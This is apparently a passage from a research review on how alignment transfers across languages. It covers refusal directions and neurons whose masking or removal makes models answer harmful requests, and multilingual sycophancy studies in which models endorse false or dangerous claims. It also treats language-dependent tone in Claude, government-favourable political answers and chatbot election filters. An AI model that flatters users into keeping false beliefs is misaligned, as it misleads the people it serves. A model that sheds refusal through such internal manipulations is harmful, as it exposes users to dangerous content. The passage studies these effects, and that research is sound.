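These effects are strong, and the comparison with random pathways rules out general damage as the cause. Oddly, masking only the shared pathways in Qwen produced more harmful replies than masking the full set that includes them. Masking the full set may have garbled some replies so badly that the judge no longer counted them as harmful.

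The shared pathways may be involved more in producing refusals than in detecting harm. The researchers identified them using harmful requests already paired with refusals, so a neuron could be included because it made the words of a refusal more likely. This would fit the findings from Bashkir and Tajik, where the model could refuse once the English direction was added but rarely did otherwise.

Training these safety pathways on harmful requests and refusals in several languages also lowered attack success rates in languages left out of the training. For Gemma 2 9B, the average rate on MultiJail in five such languages fell from 10.1% to 3.9%. The choice of pathways mattered more in Qwen3-8B than in Llama. In Qwen3-8B, training the safety pathways lowered the MultiJail rate from 28.1% to 8.3%, while training the same number of random pathways lowered it only to 26.9%. In Llama, training the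 safety pathways lowered the rate from 31.9% to 5.0%, but training random pathways achieved most of that reduction, lowering it to 9.0%.

Shared parts of a network may also serve other functions. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) split the internal states of three models into features and picked the five in each layer that best predicted harmful replies and the five that best identified the language. Removing the harm features for Hindi made harmful replies less common in all three models. Llama and Qwen also wrote much less of their output in Hindi, while Gemma continued to write in Hindi. The harm and language features for Hindi pointed in similar directions in Llama and Qwen, but not in Gemma.

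On Vietnamese prompts, Upadhyaya and Sikdar replaced the harm features for Vietnamese with those for Chinese. In Qwen, where the two sets were most alike, the share of response lines in Vietnamese fell by 61 percentage points. Trying to repair refusals in one language can therefore make a model reply in the wrong language.

English had the least in common with the other languages in this study. It shared almost none of its leading safety features with them in the late layers of Llama and Gemma, while Arabic and Russian shared about half of theirs in Qwen. This result and the finding that the English direction controls refusal in every language could both be true, because five features are a small part of an internal state and the refusal direction combines the effects of many. Two languages could rely on different leading features and still have similar directions overall.

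### Separation, detection and control

Several of the apparent disagreements arise because the studies measured different things. The silhouette score uses the whole internal state, while the AUC of a direction uses a single number for each prompt. A model can therefore have a low silhouette score and a high AUC in the same language.

Suppose that internal states have 100 numbers, each varying randomly with a standard deviation of 1, and that one of those numbers is on average 4 higher for harmful prompts than for harmless ones. The states for two prompts from the same group are typically about $\sqrt{200} \approx 14.1$ apart, and those for two prompts from different groups about $\sqrt{216} \approx 14.7$. The silhouette score is then roughly $(14.7 - 14.1)/14.7$, or 0.04, which suggests that the groups overlap almost completely. But a classifier that used only the one informative number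 would have an AUC of 0.998.

Ivanova found silhouette scores of 0.356 in English, 0.065 in Tajik and 0.046 in Bashkir. The low Tajik and Bashkir scores don't show that the model failed to detect harm in either language, and they are consistent with the high AUCs that Aziz and colleagues found in other low-resource languages.

A high AUC doesn't show that the model uses the information, because a classifier can find a pattern in the internal state that has no influence on the reply. Only interventions test for such influence, and their results favour a shared mechanism. The English direction controlled refusal in every language where researchers removed or added it, though less fully in Yoruba, Bashkir and Tajik. The same neurons promote toxic text in several languages, which is similar evidence from a different task. None of these experiments used a model with more than 14 billion parameters,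 so the largest assistants may work differently.

The interventions also show that a shared direction isn't always enough to make a model refuse. Aziz and colleagues sorted the harmful requests in low-resource languages that the models still answered after the method was applied. In Gemma, the classifier had wrongly labelled 94% of these requests harmless, so a better threshold could fix most of them. In Qwen, the classifier had correctly labelled 68% of them harmful, but the model answered them even with the direction added.

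Qwen did worst in Amharic. The classifier recognised 83.6% of the harmful requests, but the model still answered 52.1% of all the harmful requests after the direction was added. Detection mostly worked, and so did the attempt to pass the signal on. The failure seems to come later, where the signal should be turned into a refusal in Amharic, and new thresholds won't fix it.

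## Tone, agreement and political answers in deployed chatbots

Most chatbot conversations contain nothing to refuse. People ask for advice, feedback on their work or an explanation of the news, and alignment training affects how warmly the model replies, whether it corrects them and how it handles a dispute. These behaviors can also vary by language. Most of the evidence comes from real conversations and audits of finished products, so it reflects search tools and filters as well as the model's training.

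### Claude's values in 20 languages

The largest study of real use is Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026. It covers 309,815 Claude.ai conversations in which the user gave Claude a subjective task, such as advising whether to take a new job. The sample drew equally on three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and on the site's 20 most common languages, with about 5,000 conversations for each pair of model and language.

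Earlier work at Anthropic had identified 3,307 values in Claude's replies, and the researchers grouped these by hand into 339. Claude then marked each of the 339 as present or absent in every conversation. Some values tend to occur together. A reply marked "warm" is often also marked "encouraging", and less often "rigorous". This let the researchers compress the labels into four axes. In simplified form, a conversation's position on an axis is

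$$\text{position} = \sum_{j=1}^{339} w_j v_j,$$

where $v_j$ is 1 if value $j$ is present and 0 if not, and the weight $w_j$ is positive for values at one end of the axis and negative for values at the other. The researchers also controlled for each conversation's task and topic and for the values that the user expressed. Claude should therefore not look warmer in Hindi merely because Hindi speakers ask for different things or write more warmly themselves.

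The table shows the languages in which Claude leaned furthest towards each end.

| Axis | Typical values at each end | First end | Second end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Accommodation; harm reduction | Arabic | English |
| Warmth or rigour | Encouragement; accuracy | Hindi, Arabic | English, Russian |
| Depth or brevity | Nuance; compliance | English | Arabic |
| Candour or execution | Intellectual honesty; getting results | Dutch | Indonesian |

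Language made the most difference on the second and fourth axes. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude expressed warmth through polite language, humour and praise for the user's ideas and work. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and get different impressions of how good it is.

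For scale, Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.17 standard deviations towards warmth on the warmth axis, and Opus 4.6 averaged 0.10 towards rigour. If positions follow a bell curve, a random Sonnet 4.6 conversation would be warmer than a random Opus 4.6 one about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Users still notice gaps of this size, and Sonnet 4.6 has a reputation for warmth.

According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, the four axes capture only 15% of the variation that remains between conversations after the controls. Languages may therefore differ in ways that the axes miss.

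The labels are a more serious weakness, because Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models under study, produced them. If it labels ordinary Hindi courtesies as warmth, the results will show Claude as warmer in Hindi than a Hindi speaker would find it. The Decoder also reports that Anthropic reviewed labels by hand and ran a check on 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but could not rule out some remaining bias. The controls have gaps too, since people who write to Claude in Hindi may differ in age or profession from those who write in English, and Anthropic names both as possible influences on Claude's replies.

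Anthropic does not know what causes the differences. It suggests that training for consistent values may work better in languages with more data, and that the data for some languages may contain more of certain kinds of writing, such as professional prose. It is also unsure how much of the variation is desirable. Anthropic asks for warmth, caution and honesty in Claude's constitution, which describes how it wants the model to behave, but does not specify how these traits should vary by language.

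The same data could help show whether character training carries over between languages. Opus 4.7 leans more towards caution, depth and candour than Opus 4.6. If the training behind that change taught habits that all languages share, Claude's replies should have shifted about as much in Hindi as in English. A much larger shift in English would mean the habits depend on the language. The sample of about 5,000 conversations for each model in each language is large enough for this comparison.

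### Agreement with false and dangerous claims

Warmth does little harm if the reply still corrects the user's mistakes, but it may come with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested six open models of 7 to 24 billion parameters in 38 languages. They wrote 150 prompts on each of 33 topics, from entertainment to illegal activities, and translated them, for a total of 188,100 tests per model.

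Each prompt came with two fixed replies, which the models did not write. One endorsed the user's view, and the other disagreed or declined. A reply's score is the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to it, so length alone does not lower the score. The table gives the percentage of tests counted as sycophantic, meaning that the agreeing reply scored higher. The low-resource group has 14 languages, including Hindi, Tamil and Urdu. The "zero-shot" group has five languages that are almost absent from alignment data, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese.

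| Model | 19 high-resource languages | 14 low-resource languages | 5 zero-shot languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1 | 31.5 | 35.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3 | 42.5 | 45.2 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3 | 46.6 | 55.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0 | 52.8 | 57.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0 | 26.9 | 39.2 |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5 | 19.5 | 56.8 |

Every model agreed more often in the zero-shot languages than in the high-resource ones. Compared with their results in the high-resource group, Gemma barely changed in the low-resource group and Sarvam-M, a model built for Indian languages, did slightly better. Training for a language can evidently remove the gap, at least for Hindi or Tamil.

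Models also became more likely to prefer agreeing replies on dangerous topics, such as illegal activities and drug use. For Mistral, the rise from high-resource to zero-shot languages was 28.8 percentage points on these topics and 29.0 points on neutral ones. In languages like Khmer and Lao, several models preferred the agreeing reply on dangerous topics more than 70% of the time.

Shah and colleagues conclude that safety training collapses in these languages and that the models default to agreeing. Much of the rise in agreement could instead come from the models losing any clear preference. A model that understood neither reply, and had no bias towards the wording of either, would choose the agreeing one about half the time. Three of the six averages for the zero-shot group are between 55% and 57%. The score records only which reply's tokens were more probable, so a 2% difference counts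 the same as a tenfold one. Zhao and colleagues measured the same kind of probability gap between safe and unsafe answers and found that it almost vanished in Bengali. A lack of preference would also explain why the topic made so little difference.

It can't explain the rates above 70%, but features of the text might. The agreeing reply may repeat more of the user's words, which would make those tokens easier to predict. Pairing the same kinds of reply with true statements would test this, because a model that merely favours the agreeing wording would favour it whether the statement was true or false.

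The study also links sycophancy to the number of tokens a model needs per word, and treats this link as evidence of causation. But it counts any text between two spaces as a word. Khmer, Lao and Burmese do not put spaces between words, so it counts whole phrases as single words in the languages where sycophancy was highest. The correlation may partly reflect this way of counting.

Results for commercial chatbots are less alarming and less consistent. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) tested how GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku responded to tweet-style opinions and their translations into Arabic, Chinese, French, Spanish and Portuguese. All three were much less sycophantic than older models, though sycophancy still varied by language. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) cites two studies suggesting that models are more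 sycophantic outside English, and one in which models corrected false health claims more often in Hindi than in English.

Part of the disagreement may come from classifying every reply as either agreement or correction. *Pushback in a Haystack* found that models often did both in every language it tested, burying a correction among affirming phrases and hedges. A user could read such a reply and keep the false belief. This makes Claude's warmth in Hindi harder to judge, because surrounding praise may soften the correction or hide it.

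*Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) points out that agreement also has two possible causes: a model may defer to the user even when it can answer correctly, or it may lack the information to resist. More factual training in Khmer would help with missing information but not with deference. Researchers can separate the two by first asking the question neutrally in the same language, then counting only the cases where the model answered correctly and gave way when the user disagreed.

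### Answers about governments

Political answers vary even between languages with plenty of training text. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared the two answers to each question, translated into one language and unlabelled. When the question was about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3% of the time. For other questions, they chose the answer to the Chinese prompt about half the time, so Chinese answers were not more positive about everything.

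ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that when the researchers asked ChatGPT in English whether China is a democracy, it replied that China is not generally considered one. When they asked in Chinese, it replied that the answer depends on how one defines democracy.

When a model judged the answers instead of people, it rated the Chinese answer as more favourable in 72.6% of cases for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o, 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The effect was stronger in each company's larger model. Questions that real users had asked about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party gave similar results. These percentages measure how often the Chinese answer was more favourable, but not how much more favourable it was.

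Waight and colleagues trace the difference to pretraining data. In a public collection of Chinese web text, 1.64% of documents shared long passages with news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on which leader or institution was named.

To test whether such text could change a model's answers, they continued pretraining Llama 2 13B on Chinese documents, then gave it ordinary alignment training in English. After training on 6,400 scripted news articles, the model answered questions in Chinese more favourably to the Chinese government than the original model did almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news and random Chinese web pages also made the answers more favourable, but by less. The effect spread to traditional Chinese and Japanese, and more weakly to Korean,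 in line with how many tokens each shares with simplified Chinese.

In this experiment, the model learned an opinion from Chinese text, and later alignment training in English did not remove it. However, that training may have contained nothing about Chinese politics, so the experiment is a weak test of whether English examples can correct an opinion when they address it.

The pattern extends beyond China. The researchers compared 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of a language, using about 134 questions for each country. Where the press was less free, GPT and Claude models were more favourable to the government in the country's own language than in English. Where the press was most free, the models' answers differed little between the two languages or were slightly more favourable in English. This comparison is weaker evidence than the training experiment because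 countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways. However, nobody outside the companies knows how closely that experiment resembles commercial training.

For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, asked ten models for protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and governments. It made all the requests in English so that differences in language ability would not confuse the result. The models refused 14% of requests about five places where criticism is largely free, such as Chile and Taiwan, and 34% of requests about five where the authorities punish it, such as Thailand and Saudi Arabia. Political answers can therefore vary a great deal by country even when the language stays the same, so an audit that asks about Iran in Persian and Britain in English would mix the effects of country and language.

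### Persian and English answers about antisemitism

In July 2026 the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, published *Lost in Translation* (not the refusal benchmark of nearly the same name). The ADL asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Fast, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1 eight questions about antisemitism and the Iran war, each ten times in English and ten times in Persian. It reports 800 replies, but this design would produce 640.

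All four chatbots identified and rejected antisemitism less readily in Persian than in English. Asked in English whether Donald Trump was acting as a "puppet for the Jews", Grok said no credible evidence supported the idea and called it a conspiracy theory. One Persian reply denied it only "in the strictest sense". Asked whether Iran spreads antisemitism, Gemini acknowledged that it does in nearly every English reply, but rarely in Persian.

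The Persian replies were also shorter and less up to date. ChatGPT included nearly 300 links in its English replies and none in its Persian ones. Gemini's English replies named the war and mentioned American casualties, but its Persian replies discussed what might happen if a war began.

The ADL separates missing sources and outdated facts, which it describes as failures of knowledge that help no one in any language, from the reluctance to name antisemitism. That reluctance is partly a matter of interpretation. One prompt asked whether recent American behaviour had been "Jewlike". The Persian equivalent is a derogatory but familiar adjective that people use without much comment, so it would often go unremarked in a model's Persian training text. The English word is rare and immediately recognisable as a slur. The English prompt is therefore stranger than the Persian one, even though they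 have the same literal meaning. Tests written locally avoid this problem.

The audit gives no rates for the softer language, so it can't show how large the difference is or which chatbot did worst. Its researchers mostly read the Persian replies in translations by a Gemini model, and a native speaker reviewed only 20 replies. The researchers also knew which replies had been in Persian, unlike the assistants in the study of Chinese answers. Counting links requires no translation or judgement, so the link count is the audit's most reliable result.

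That result may have little to do with alignment. If ChatGPT searched the web for the English questions but not for the Persian ones, the Persian replies would lack links and recent news even if the underlying model treated the two languages alike. An audit of the finished product can't show whether the search tool didn't run or the model didn't use the results.

### Election filters outside the model

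An older case shows how misleading a deployed chatbot can be as evidence about its underlying model. In 2024, Microsoft and Google began to block election questions in their chatbots. In *(S)elected Moderation* (2024), a report for the European research group AI Forensics, Romano, Stanusch and colleagues tested Microsoft's Copilot with 50 questions about that year's European Parliament elections and 50 about the American ones. They asked each question twice in ten languages.

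Copilot blocked 90% of the questions about the European elections in English, 80% in Polish, 74% in Italian, 72% in French and 58% in Spanish. It blocked only 28% in German and between 20% and 30% in Dutch, Greek, Romanian and Swedish. *Inconsistent and Unreliable*, a follow-up by Democracy Reporting International in June of that year, had also found that Copilot refused questions about the electoral process in English but still gave some wrong answers in other languages.

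Romano and colleagues found signs that a separate program was blocking the replies and replacing them with a stock phrase, so this pattern may not be a failure of refusal training to carry over from English. Blocking depended on a question's wording as well as its language. Across five languages, Copilot blocked 81% of questions that contained "European parliamentary" and 62% when "Euro" replaced it. Google's Gemini blocked 98 of 100 questions on its website, in five languages. Gemini models refused none of the ten English requests about election campaigns that the researchers sent through the programming interface, where the filter was absent.

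Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025) later published a scholarly version of the audit. Its figures describe filters that are now more than two years old, and do not show whether the models themselves had learned to refuse. The effect on a German voter was the same either way, but research on transfer should test the model through the programming interface as well as on the website, as some of the refusal benchmarks do.

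### Uneven training or fitting adaptation

When a chatbot's replies differ between languages, alignment training may have worked less well in one of them, or the model may have adapted to how speakers of that language talk. Both can be true of the same reply. Anthropic's results fit either explanation. Claude was rigorous in English, which has by far the most data, as one would expect if training were uneven. But Russian ranked with English, and Claude's replies were most candid in Dutch, which has much less text than either. Conversational norms could explain that, but so could some peculiarity of the Dutch data.

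The word *adaptation* also needs care, since matching local text does not by itself make a difference from English desirable. A model that imitates its Persian training data matches the way people write Persian, and so repeats a slur without comment. A model that answers in Chinese in the style of the Chinese press reflects text that the state has scripted and censored, which is poor evidence of what Chinese speakers would want from a chatbot. But a difference from English is not always a fault, because English conversation has its own norms.

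In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 requests for advice based on 55 questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about subjects such as religion, abortion and authority. Some requests began with a sentence naming the user's country, one of twelve. This changed how Claude framed its advice but had no detectable effect on the position it took. Its positions were closest to public opinion in Germany and the Netherlands, but on most questions they fell outside the range of the national averages for all the countries surveyed.

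The test changed the user's stated country, not the language. Given that explicit cue, Claude changed how it presented its advice but kept the advice the same. Some would call that too little adaptation, since a user in Egypt gets roughly Northern European advice with a local presentation. If changing the language changes the advice itself, as it did for questions about China, the training data is a more likely cause than a considered response to the user's culture.

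Researchers could test whether Claude's criticism differs between languages in substance or only in manner. They could put five known flaws in a business plan, have native speakers write it in Hindi and Russian, and count how many flaws Claude points out in each. If it points out the same number but adds more praise in Hindi, only the manner differs. If it mentions four in Russian and two in Hindi, the Hindi speaker is getting worse advice, whatever the local norms of politeness. Researchers should also ask readers to list the flaws afterwards, because corrections don't help readers who fail to notice them.

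Researchers can also vary language and place separately, since many people in Delhi write to chatbots in English and many Hindi speakers live in London. If Claude's warmth changes with the language, wherever the user is, that suggests the cause is patterns in the Hindi data or norms attached to the language. If it changes with the stated place, Claude is responding to what it infers about the user.

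Another approach is to add training examples in Hindi that show the intended character and see what changes. If Claude then corrects more errors and Hindi speakers prefer the result, the earlier behaviour came from a gap in training. If they find the new replies rude, and the earlier replies made the same corrections, the earlier tone suited them better.

Asking speakers what they want, as Anthropic proposes to do, is necessary for setting a chatbot's tone but less reliable for deciding when it should agree with them. Many researchers attribute sycophancy to training on human preferences, because people tend to reward replies that agree with them. A Hindi speaker, for example, may well prefer a reply that praises a bad business plan. Data on whether the business survived would be better evidence, but would take longer to collect.
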